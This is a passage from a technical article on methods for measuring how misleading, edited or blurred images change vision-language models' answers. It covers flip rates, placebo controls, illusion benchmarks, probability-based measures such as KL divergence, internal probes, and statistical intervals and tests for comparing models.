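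Instability inflates flip rates and overturn rates, but it affects accuracy losses such as MVI-Sensitivity less, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Kim and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B changed its answer at least once on 29% of the portraits over six runs, while its accuracy stayed almost the same.

Instability also can't explain the very low scores on pictures like those of animals with extra legs. When Vo and colleagues ran each question five times, at least one answer was right for only 27% of the questions.

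### Slight edits and the number of attempts

Even edits that barely change a picture can change the answer. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) present VisFlip, a method for testing this. They used physics questions from M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning with images, and brightened or darkened each image by 0.45 to 0.65 exposure units. One unit doubles or halves the light.

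| Model | Accuracy on original images | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

These rates appear to be the share of images for which at least one exposure change altered the answer. According to the appendix, each image received 15 random exposure changes, so GPT-5.5's rate per edit could be as low as 0.6% if each affected image flipped only once.

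In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 slight edits to each image, such as rotating it or shifting it sideways by a few pixels. On average, an edit changed 7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, but 36% of the images had at least one changed answer. If every edit had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, about 86% of the images would have had at least one change, so the changes must be concentrated in certain images. For GPT-4o, 8% of the sideways shifts changed the answer, and 19% of the images had at least one changed answer.

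If the flips in VisFlip are similarly concentrated, GPT-5.5's rate would be around 2–4% per edit. That rate is the better comparison for a benchmark that shows each misleading image once, because subtracting 9.6% would remove too much.

Some of the flips may also come from instability in the models' answers. Jung and colleagues report no repeated runs on unedited images for GPT-5.5 or Claude, and GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers about portraits when nothing had changed. The physics questions probably include fewer borderline cases, so the rate of such changes may be lower there. The open models' flips are easier to interpret because the researchers ran these models with settings that should make them repeatable, and one complete rerun reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. The exposure changes therefore almost certainly caused those flips.

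The same kind of edit can flip answers much more often on some questions than on others. In another part of the study, similar exposure changes flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's answer on 43% of the physics images but 19% of the robot scenes. The background flip rate should therefore come from the same questions as the misleading edits.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also wrote red text such as "Answer 'No'" across the images, so the effect of a visible suggestion can be compared with that of a harmless edit. The text changed 34% of GPT-4o's answers, compared with 8% for a sideways shift, a difference of 26 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rates were 9% and 6%, a difference of only 3 points. Because the text sometimes suggested the right answer, these differences measure how much it influenced the models rather than how often it misled them.

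### Targeted, random and irrelevant edits

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared targeted edits with two kinds of placebo. Four small models judged whether an image was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home", and explained why. GPT-5 turned each explanation into an instruction to weaken the evidence it mentioned, and an image editor made the change. The edit counted as effective if it lowered the probability of the model's original answer by any amount, even if the answer stayed the same.

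On average, 66.7% of the targeted edits lowered this probability, compared with 46.1% of random edits, which the editor made without knowing the explanation or the message, and 49.1% of edits that were visible but irrelevant to persuasiveness. The difference is 20.6 percentage points for the random edits and 17.6 for the irrelevant ones.

The placebo rates are high because of how the edits are scored. An edit with no systematic effect should still lower the probability about half the time. The 66.7% for targeted edits is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. Irrelevant edits reached 49.1%, so the largest possible difference was about 51 points, and the targeted edits achieved roughly a third of that.

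Subtracting the rates for irrelevant edits can also reverse a ranking. The original Gemma-3-4B scored 63.5%, and a version trained with rewards for right answers scored 56.4%. After subtraction, the original has 9.2 points left and the trained version has 12.5.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of placebo. A version of Phi-3.5-Vision trained in the same way scored 53.8% on targeted edits, 46.4% on irrelevant ones and 16.3% on random ones. Subtracting the placebo score leaves an effect of 7.4 points with irrelevant edits or 37.5 points with random ones. The random edits lowered the probability in only about one case in six, so they were not neutral and made a poor placebo for this model.

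A placebo can't correct for targeted edits that fail. Three people compared original and edited images, and in 131 of 175 cases (75%) at least two of them agreed that the edit had shifted persuasiveness in the intended direction. The score also depends on the image editor. With a different editor, the trained version of Gemma scored 67.3% instead of 56.4%, so the placebo and the targeted edits should come from the same editor.

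### Illusions with and without the misleading pattern

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VI-Probe, a benchmark built around matched controls. It covers 27 classic illusions, of which 11 concern size or length, 7 colour or brightness, and 9 orientation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines are equally long, but the arrowheads at their ends make one look longer to people. Models often answer correctly that the lines are equal. They may have compared the lines, or recognised the picture and given the textbook answer.

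To tell these apart, the researchers also drew versions, at ten strengths, in which the lines really do differ, so the textbook answer is wrong. They made controls for both versions by removing the arrowheads that cause the illusion, which they call inducers.

| | With arrowheads | Without arrowheads |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lines | Classic illusion | Control |
| Unequal lines | Inverted illusion | Inverted control |

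If a model detects that two lines are unequal without arrowheads but not with them, it can distinguish their lengths, so something about the arrowheads must cause the error. Removing the arrowheads also simplifies the picture, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the misleading cue. Replacing the arrowheads with plain vertical bars would keep the number of marks the same.

### Opposite questions

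The researchers asked two opposite questions about each image, such as "Are the two lines the same length?" and "Are the two lines different in length?" If a model answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, the answers are consistent, and with only two possible answers they must then be both right or both wrong. This gives four measures:

- Polarity-flip consistency is the share of question pairs with opposite answers.
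- Polarity-flip accuracy is the share in which both answers are right.
- "Coherent but wrong" is the share in which the answers are opposite but both wrong.
- The template fixation index is the share in which the model gives the same answer to both questions.

GPT-5 was consistent on 92.3% of pairs, with both answers right on 61.2% and both wrong on 31.1%. It gave the same answer twice on the other 7.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer twice on 46.8% of pairs, only slightly less often than a model that picks "yes" or "no" at random. A model that always answers "yes" would be consistent on 0% of pairs.

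High consistency shows that a model handles the two wordings correctly, but not that it used the image. A model that always answered as if the lines were equal, regardless of the image, would be perfectly consistent.

To compare illusions with controls, Sun and colleagues count an image as correct only if both answers are right, which lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%. This scoring prevents a model from gaining accuracy by habitually answering "yes". A preference for judging things equal would still help on most of the classic illusions and hurt on the inverted ones, but it should also affect the controls, so comparing illusions with controls can reveal it.

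### The illusion multiplier

The illusion multiplier, R, is the change in accuracy between classic and inverted illusions, divided by the same change on the controls:

R = |Acc(classic illusion) − Acc(inverted illusion)| / (|Acc(control) − Acc(inverted control)| + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% on classic illusions to 4.45% on inverted ones, a drop of 87.27 points. On the controls it fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, a drop of 44.31 points. Dividing the first drop by the second gives an R of 1.97. A drop about half as large therefore occurred without any illusion, perhaps because some differences were hard to see or because GPT-5 tends to judge things equal.

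Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell by 8.34 points on illusions (from 22.41% to 14.07%) and by 63.76 points on controls (from 74.48% to 10.72%), so its R is 0.13. R would be about 1 if the two drops were nearly identical, as the paper describes them.

The model got so few classic illusions right that it had little accuracy to lose, so its R of 0.13 doesn't show that it resists illusions. Even if it had failed on every inverted illusion, its R would have been only 0.35. Sun and colleagues take an R below 1 as a sign of weak basic vision, which fits this model. But this cap on R also weakens their conclusion that more capable models rely more on memory, because a model usually needs high accuracy on the classic illusions to get a high R.

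Another test gives stronger evidence that GPT-5 relies on memory. The researchers removed the lines from the Müller-Lyer illusion, leaving only the arrowheads, and asked the same questions. GPT-5 still answered in every case that the lines were equal. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 64% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in none.

They also told the models to disregard prior knowledge and judge only what was visible. GPT-5's accuracy on inverted size illusions rose from 2% to 66%, which they take as proof that it could already see the differences. But its accuracy on the classic versions fell from 98% to 14%. A model that always answered "different" would get all of the inverted illusions right and none of the classic ones. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5 answering "different" by default. The controls are better evidence that it can see at least some of the differences, because with the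 same instruction it got all the equal ones right and 65% of the unequal ones.

### Subtracting the control or dividing by it

Another measure is the drop on illusions minus the drop on the controls, which gives the extra loss in percentage points. The first three columns of numbers below are calculated from the paper's accuracies. A negative drop means accuracy rose on the inverted images.

| Model | Drop on illusions | Drop on controls | Extra loss | R |
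|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 44.3 | 43.0 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6 | 41.9 | 12.7 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.3 | 63.1 | 15.2 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40.4 | 39.8 | 0.6 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −5.1 | 22.2 | −27.4 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.3 | 63.8 | −55.4 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −1.2 | −10.3 | 9.1 | 0.12 |

Both methods rank GPT-5 first, but they rank Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in opposite orders. The extra loss is larger for GPT-5 Mini, while R is higher for Gemini because Gemini lost less on the controls. Subtraction makes sense if the illusion adds a fixed number of errors to those the model would make anyway, and division makes sense if it multiplies them. VI-Probe has too few conditions to show which assumption is more accurate.

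Like the relative drop, R becomes erratic when its denominator is small. Suppose a model loses 10 points on illusions.

| Drop on controls | Extra loss | R |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | 2.0 |
| 2 points | 8 points | 4.8 |
| 1 point | 9 points | 9.1 |
| 0 points | 10 points | 100 |

With 100 control images, each image counts for one percentage point. One changed answer can therefore double R, but it moves the extra loss by only one point. When the drop on the controls is zero, R depends entirely on the 0.001 in the formula. The table gives accuracies as fractions, so 10 points is 0.10. With percentages, the last R would be 10,000.

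None of the 15 models has a drop on the controls this close to zero over the whole benchmark, but the problem does appear for single illusions. On the Müller-Lyer illusion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both lost 99 points. On the controls, GPT-5 lost 45 points and Claude only 6, so R is about 2 for GPT-5 and 16 for Claude. Subtraction also shows a larger extra loss for Claude, but the relative difference is much smaller, at 93 points compared with 54 for GPT-5.

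R, like MVI-Sensitivity, uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on the inverted Müller-Lyer images than on the classic ones (61% against 55%), and its accuracy on the controls fell by about one point. Its R is roughly 5, higher than GPT-5's, even though the inverted illusion caused no loss of accuracy. GPT-4o-mini got 20% of the classic size illusions right and 67% of the inverted ones. It still ranks as slightly more susceptible than GPT-4o by R (1.15 against 1.04), even though GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 50 points.

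The signs matter for low scores too. GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-3B have almost the same R, although GPT-5 Nano improved on both kinds of inverted image and Qwen got worse on both.

Subtraction avoids these problems but can also mislead when a model is weak. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's extra loss is −55 points because it does poorly on the classic illusions, not because the inducers help it. Both methods also combine four accuracies, so errors from small samples add up. Reporting all four accuracies lets readers see which of these problems applies.

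### What a curve over edit strength adds

A change tested at only one strength may be too subtle for any model to detect or so obvious that hardly any model fails. Testing several strengths shows whether a model responds to the change and at what strength it starts to. Here are invented accuracies for two models that judge unequal lines equally well without arrowheads.

| Difference in length | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
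|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, no arrowheads | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Model S, with arrowheads | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Model T, with arrowheads | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

A test that used only the 5% difference in length would make the models look alike, with losses of 40 and 47 points. At a 40% difference, S loses one point and T loses 95. With the arrowheads, S needs about twice the difference in length to reach the same accuracy. T gives the same answer however unequal the lines are, as one would expect of a model that recognises the illusion and recalls the textbook answer.

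Sun and colleagues report a similar contrast. As the strength increased, GPT-5's accuracy on inverted illusions stayed between 0 and 5%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rose from 22% to 40%. They conclude that memory completely overrides visual input in GPT-5, whereas the two compete in Claude. At the greatest strength, GPT-5 ranked second of the 15 models on the controls and last on the illusions.

Some details of these curves are hard to trust. GPT-5's accuracy on the controls reportedly fell from 70% to 25% as the differences grew, although larger differences should be easier to see. The paper doesn't explain this drop. It also describes the gap between GPT-5's two curves as constant, at about 62 points, but the gap can't be constant if one curve fell by 45 points and the other barely moved. The flat curve on illusions is more credible, because GPT-5's average over all ten strengths was only 4.45%.

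The researchers also measured how strong a change had to be for people to notice it about 95% of the time. Most models failed on the inverted illusions even before that point, but did reasonably well on controls with the same differences. So the differences were not simply too small for these models to detect.

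## Changes in answer probabilities

Flip rates and accuracy losses record only whether the final answer changed. But a misleading cue can greatly increase the probability of the wrong option without changing the answer, or change the answer through a tiny shift in probability if the model was almost undecided. Measures based on answer probabilities can distinguish these cases.

### Divergence and margins

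Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the only wrong answer 10%. After an edit, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The model still answers correctly, but it is much less certain. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of such a shift by comparing the probabilities before the edit, P, with those after it, Q:

KL divergence = sum over all answers of P × ln(P / Q)

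In this case the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4), or about 0.23 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the probabilities go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the answer flips, but the divergence is only about 0.0008 nats.

A margin shows whether an image edit moved the model towards the right or the wrong answer. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's, so it falls when the model moves towards the wrong answer. KL divergence doesn't show the direction of the change because it is never negative.

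| Probability of the right answer | KL divergence | Change in margin | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 0.23 | −1.79 | No |
| 51% to 49% | 0.0008 | −0.08 | Yes |
| 60% to 90% | 0.31 | +1.79 | No |
| 5% to 95% | 2.65 | +5.89 | Yes |

An edit that raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 90% produces a larger divergence than one that lowers it from 90% to 60%, even though the first edit helped the model. The margin covers only two answers, so on a question with four options it doesn't measure any shift to the other two.

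The change in entropy, a model's overall uncertainty, would be a poor substitute for KL divergence because it can miss a change of answer. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) describes a model that is confident in a wrong answer without the image and equally confident in the right answer with it. Its entropy hardly changes, but the KL divergence is large.

### The Visual Sensitivity Index

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tests whether models rely on the part of the image that a question is about. A program picks out the main noun phrase in the question, such as "spoon", and an object detector looks for a matching region. The program then heavily blurs that region, or the whole image if the detector finds no match. The Visual Sensitivity Index is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities for the original and blurred images, calculated from the 50 most probable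 tokens.

Zhang tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks. POPE asks whether an object is in a photograph, MMVP asks about basic visual features in pairs of similar pictures, and HallusionBench includes charts and illusions. Zhang counts a sample as insensitive if its index is below 0.05. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40–97% of the samples were insensitive.

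A model can be labeled insensitive even when its answer probabilities change noticeably. On a question with two possible answers, a fall from 90% to 79% stays below the threshold, and so does a fall from 55% to 45%, which changes the more likely answer. The models also clearly respond to images in general. On 200 samples, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to blurring the region about 42% of the time, but to blurring the whole image only 6% of the time.

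Some low scores probably reflect correct behaviour. About half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, yet the detector found a region for over 97% of all the questions, so it must often have matched the name of an absent object to something else in the picture. The correct answer is still "no" after that region is blurred, so a good model's answer should not change.

The models partly agreed on which samples they were insensitive to. Zhang ranked the samples by their index for each model and correlated the rankings (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation). The correlation averaged 0.40 across all pairs of models. It was 0.55 on POPE, 0.34 on MMVP and 0.32 on HallusionBench. Models from the same family agreed more than others (0.51 against 0.37). A correlation of 0.40 supports the claim that some samples tend to produce low scores in most models, while much of the ordering depends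 on the model. This is a weaker claim than Zhang's conclusion that insensitivity is a property of the samples and not of the models.

### What the encoder registers

A model's output might stay the same because its vision encoder did not detect the blur. To test this, Zhang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell blurred images from clean ones using only the numbers the encoder produces. The test used 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B had an index below 0.05. With each model's own encoder, the probe was right 72–79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' top answers changed on only 2–11% of the same images.

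Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66–0.71 between the encoder and the output. The size of that gap means little, because random guessing would give a probe score of 0.5, and the subtraction would then show a gap of 0.4 or more even if the encoder had registered nothing. Zhang also picked the images for their stable output, which keeps the number of changed answers low, at least for Qwen3-VL.

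The probe shows that the blur detectably changed the encoder's output. But detecting a blurry patch is easier than extracting the detail that decides the answer, and the probe tested only detection. The probes did better (86–91%) on images where Qwen3-VL was sensitive, so the blur may have been more noticeable in those images.

### Mixed results for predicting errors

A model that ignores the relevant part of the image should make more mistakes, so errors should be more common on samples with a low index. On POPE, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% for the fifth of samples with the lowest index and 0% for the fifth with the highest. On MMVP the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% for the lowest fifth and 25% for the highest.

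Zhang also calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower index than a randomly chosen right one. An index that couldn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones would score 50%. Results on the three benchmarks were typically 45–60%. The best results came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B on another benchmark, MMStar, where Zhang blurred the whole image. They were 85% for maths and 87% for science, but were based on only 34 and 46 questions, respectively. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on maths, the result was 29%, so its wrong answers tended to have the higher index.

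A simpler warning sign, the probability a model gives its top answer, was the best predictor in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The index alone was best in one, and a mixture of signals that included it was best in seven. Zhang picked the winner for each combination from many candidates after seeing the results, which favours the mixtures. The comparison also leaves out unusable answers, including 333 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 500 answers on POPE, in which the model kept repeating the same token.

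### Removing evidence and adding false evidence

The Visual Sensitivity Index can't replace a test with misleading images, because blurring a region removes evidence, while a misleading edit adds false or conflicting evidence. When the decisive part of a picture is blurred out, a model should usually become less certain, so a low index may be a bad sign. When someone adds a poster of a dog to a room without dogs, the right answer stays the same, so a small shift in answer probabilities is a good sign. A model can also be insensitive to blur and still be misled by the poster.

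*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) defines reliance as the average probability of the wrong answer after a misleading edit minus the average under a matched control. One version of the test pastes a sentence onto the image that denies a visible object is there, while the control sentence agrees that it is. Another erases an object but leaves the things that usually surround it, and the control question asks about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited image. A rise from 10% to 40% in the probability of the wrong answer adds 30 points to reliance even if the model's answer stays the same.

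Reliance also predicted failures on photographs that the researchers had not edited. They pasted words naming absent objects onto 100 images and ranked the models by their reliance on those words. This ranking correlated with how much handwritten stickers in real photographs misled the same models (0.76 across 30 models, and 0.93 across nine that were not used to design the score). The result was weaker for scene context. On a set of web images chosen to make models report absent objects, a model's general tendency to say "yes" predicted its errors better than reliance did (0.70 against 0.59).

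### Internal and output margins

Probabilities can also show how much an edit affected a model that failed to change its answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 counting pairs from the benchmark by Vo and colleagues, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones, giving an MVI-Sensitivity of 96%. It repeated its answer on the edited image in 131 of those 138 pairs. Telling it to "count the legs" made little difference, as it still repeated its correct first answer in 120 of 132 pairs.

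The model processes each token through 36 layers, and every layer passes on a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer to read a count from 1 to 9 out of the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. They trained the probes on other photographs, in which the model had counted correctly. Two margins then describe each image:

- The internal margin is the probe's score for the edited count minus its score for the familiar count.
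- The output margin is the same difference between the model's own scores. These scores are logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities.

An update is the margin for the edited image minus the margin for the normal image. A positive update means the edit moved the probe or the model towards the new count.

The probes often found the right count when the model gave the wrong one. In about half of the edited images for which Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar count, a probe in at least one reliable middle layer gave the new count a probability above 50%. The share was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. This suggests that many errors arise after the model has encoded the edit. But it doesn't explain the other half of the smaller model's errors, and checking many layers makes it more likely that some probe exceeds 50% by chance.

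Zhou and colleagues then checked whether pairs with a larger internal update also had a larger output update. The link was weak in layers 12–23, where an internal update one standard deviation larger went with an output update only 0.12 logits larger, compared with 0.88 logits in layers 24–35. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-7B also showed a strong link only in their later layers. Some of the link in later layers is unavoidable, because the model calculates its answer from the last hidden state, so a probe on that state should agree with the output.

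A causal experiment ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the unedited image but replaced the last prompt token's hidden state at one layer with the state from the edited image. Replacements in the middle layers had little effect on the output margin. The effect jumped from 0.07 to 0.22 logits at layer 27 and reached 0.30 at the final layer.

A replacement at the final layer produces exactly the output for the edited image, so 0.30 logits is also the average effect of the whole edit. If the familiar count were 20 times as probable as the new one before the edit, a shift of this size would leave it about 15 times as probable. The edits rarely changed Qwen's answer, and on average they moved the margin between the two counts only slightly.

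### Where the visual information sits

The model may still use the image in the middle layers, despite the weak effect there. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, made similar replacements with pictures of things in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They put hidden states from the ordinary image into the run on the altered one. The answer changed from the visible colour to the usual one in 0–1% of cases when they replaced only the last token's state, in at most 2% when they replaced the text tokens' states, and in 51–84% when they replaced the image tokens' states. In the layers they tested, the information about colour was therefore still mostly in the image tokens, which Zhou and colleagues left unchanged.

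Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also measured how much the hidden states differed between the blue and the yellow banana. In most of their ten models, the difference was about as large when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". The size of the difference had a correlation of only 0.20 with success, compared with 0.85 for the margin in the final layer, which largely determines the answer. The low correlation suggests that models that gave the usual colour had registered the altered one about as strongly as models that answered correctly. However, a large difference doesn't prove that the model had identified the colour.

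### Answers that survive every blur

Zhou and colleagues also tested three models on twelve benchmarks with seven increasing levels of blur, the strongest of which made object outlines unrecognisable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level. By this measure, 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers were unchanged, compared with 29% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48% for LLaVA. Comparing only the clean and the most blurred images would have raised these figures to 49%, 45% and 58%, because some answers changed and later changed back.

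On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were 93.3% correct. The researchers take this as a sign that benchmarks reward answers that don't depend on visual detail. A simpler habit, saying "no" whenever the model can't make anything out, could produce similar numbers, because the original "no" answers would all stay the same and most of them were right. Answer probabilities would help here by showing whether the model became less certain as the picture disappeared.

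### Access to probabilities

Researchers can calculate these measures for open models, which they run themselves, but companies often restrict access to their own models' probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets developers use Claude through OpenAI's software ignores requests for token probabilities. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that such a request worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini without a useful error message.

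Testers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 attempts, the estimate for an answer whose true probability is 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and an answer whose probability is 1% has more than a one-in-three chance of never appearing. This method would detect a shift from 90% to 60%, but it would miss most of the small changes in the counting experiment.

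Even with full access, testers must decide which words count as an answer. A model may split its probability between "yellow" and "Yellow", so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues checked six written forms of each colour and used the highest score.

Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences is riskier, because a model may favor its own wording regardless of what the reply says. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced images with black rectangles and compared the probability of each model's reply with that of a prepared refusal, such as "The image is completely black." An early version of the paper treated a reply more probable than the refusal as evidence that the model had invented an answer. But the model's own reply was more probable in all but one of 6,828 cases, even when it was itself a refusal. When Hong and Quan sorted the replies by content instead, the share of cases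 in which a model detected that the image was missing but still invented an answer fell from 75.9% to 28.1%.

### Long reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons at length, its final answer mostly repeats a conclusion it has already written down, so the probability of that answer may be close to 100% regardless of how the model reached the conclusion. Testers can't always avoid this by switching reasoning off, because OpenAI doesn't allow it for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

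In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tested three reasoning models on three benchmarks. Uncertainty averaged over the whole response was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but uncertainty in the answer itself was not a consistent sign of error. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token. Attention to the parts of the image needed for the answer had fallen by 53–91% by the end of the response.

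Removing the image partway through a response gives a more direct test. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) compared the next-token probabilities with and without the image, using the Hellinger distance, a symmetric alternative to KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. The distance dropped sharply as the response grew. This doesn't prove that the image had stopped mattering, because the text written so far may already describe what the model needs.

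*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports that, in counting tasks, blocking access to the image after the model had processed the question lowered accuracy when the model reasoned step by step, but not when it answered directly. Measuring answer probabilities at the first answer token is therefore reasonable for direct answers, but it can miss much of the image's influence when a model reasons first.

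### Calibration, thresholds and the choice of region

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are right. Many models are overconfident, some more than others, which makes their KL divergences hard to compare. Suppose an edit lowers the margin by two logits in two models. One goes from 99.9% to 99.3% on the right answer, a divergence of about 0.004. The other goes from 70% to 24%, a divergence of about 0.47. The second model appears about a hundred times as sensitive by KL divergence, although the margin fell equally in both. Margins aren't fully comparable across models either, because a model that generally produces larger logits will also show larger changes in them.

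Confidence doesn't show whether a cue has misled a model. Mohammad and Younis report that when text pasted onto an image said that a visible object was absent, the models it misled still had an average confidence of 86%, compared with 94% on clean images.

The choice of threshold is also arbitrary. Zhang found no clear break between sensitive and insensitive samples. For Qwen3-VL-8B, about 42% of samples fell below 0.05 but only 24.5% below 0.01. Hong and Quan used the KL divergence between a model's outputs on the real image and on a black one to help sort responses into types of failure. Raising their threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the share of invented answers in their main category from 35.8% to 14.7% for the same models. A high divergence isn't always a bad sign in that test, since a model that correctly reports that the image is black also produces one.

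The choice of region can matter more than the strength of the blur. When Zhang halved or doubled the strength, the ranking of the samples changed little, with correlations of 0.76–0.97. Blurring the whole image instead of the region gave a very different ranking, with an average correlation of 0.24. The detector failed on about 19% of HallusionBench questions, many of them about charts, so the index for that benchmark mixes scores from regional and whole-image blurs.

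## Comparing models by their sensitivity

On MVI-Bench's mirror images, MVI-Sensitivity is 18.0% for GPT-5 Chat and 22.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 Chat got 89 of the 104 normal images and 73 of the misleading ones right, while GPT-4.1 got 90 and 70. With four more right answers on the misleading images, GPT-4.1 would have had the lower sensitivity. A different set of 104 mirror scenes could easily have produced that change, so the gap is weak evidence that mirrors mislead GPT-5 Chat less.

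### How precise a single score is

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the term "data noise" for the variation from testing on one set of questions instead of another equally good one. A confidence interval estimates its size. Over many repeats of the test with new questions, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value.

For MVI-Sensitivity, it is easiest to start from the share of accuracy that a model keeps, Acc_m / Acc_n. *The Wald confidence interval for the ratio of paired probabilities* (2024), part of the documentation of a statistics package, gives the standard error of the natural logarithm of this share:

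Standard error = √((b + c) / ((a + b)(a + c)))

The letters here stand for numbers of pairs, not percentages. GPT-5 Chat's accuracies are enough to calculate that b is 16 larger than c, but not to calculate b or c itself. About 4% of cases across the benchmark fall in c, so it is reasonable to assume that c is four pairs, which makes b 20 and a 69. The logarithm of the share kept is then ln(73/89), or −0.198, and its standard error is √(24 / (89 × 73)), or 0.061. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and exponentiating the results gives a range of 73–92% for the share kept, which is a sensitivity of 8–27%.

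| Mirror images | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on normal images | 89 of 104 | 90 of 104 |
| Right on misleading images | 73 of 104 | 70 of 104 |
| Assumed b and c | 20 and 4 | 24 and 4 |
| MVI-Sensitivity | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| 95% interval | 8–27% | 11–32% |

GPT-5 Chat's interval stays above zero however many pairs are in c. It would be 10–26% with no pairs in c, and 3–30% with 15, the most that its accuracies allow.

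Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, point out that two percentages are enough to calculate a confidence interval for two separate groups, but not for paired data. They show how to recover the missing counts when a study reports the p-value of a paired test. In their example, 70% of 60 patients with a fungal infection died, compared with 50% of 60 matched patients without one. From these percentages and a p-value of 0.023, they calculated all four counts and an interval of 0.53–0.95 for the ratio of the two death rates. Benchmark authors could make this reconstruction unnecessary by publishing the four counts.

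Intervals like these tend to be slightly too narrow on small benchmarks. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), standard 95% intervals for a single accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The problem is worst for perfect scores. The human participants in MVI-Bench got every occlusion image right, so the formula gives them a sensitivity of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. For single accuracies, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which has a width above zero even at 100%. For a paired ratio, Bonett and Price (2006) combine two Wilson intervals into one in *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Binomial Proportions Based on Paired Data*.

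### Testing for a real difference

McNemar's test checks whether a drop in accuracy is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the pairs with the same result on both images. If the misleading images were no harder than the normal ones, the remaining pairs should split about evenly between b and c, like coin tosses:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For GPT-5 Chat on mirrors, z is 16 / √24, or 3.3. If there were no real difference, a result this extreme would occur only about once in a thousand tests. The drop is therefore almost certainly real, though its size is uncertain.

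When few pairs differ, the version of the test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe a study of 21 children before and after a transplant. Seven had a breathing problem only after the transplant, and one had it only before. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, while the exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.070. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.039 here. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% across 9,595 scenarios.

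The same test can compare two models on the same images by counting those that only one of them got right. On the misleading mirror images, GPT-5 Chat got three more right than GPT-4.1. This lead cannot be statistically significant, because even if the models differed in correctness on only three images, the mid-p value would be 0.125. Over all 624 misleading images, GPT-5 Chat got six more right. That lead would be significant only if the models differed in correctness on eight images or fewer, which is very unlikely.

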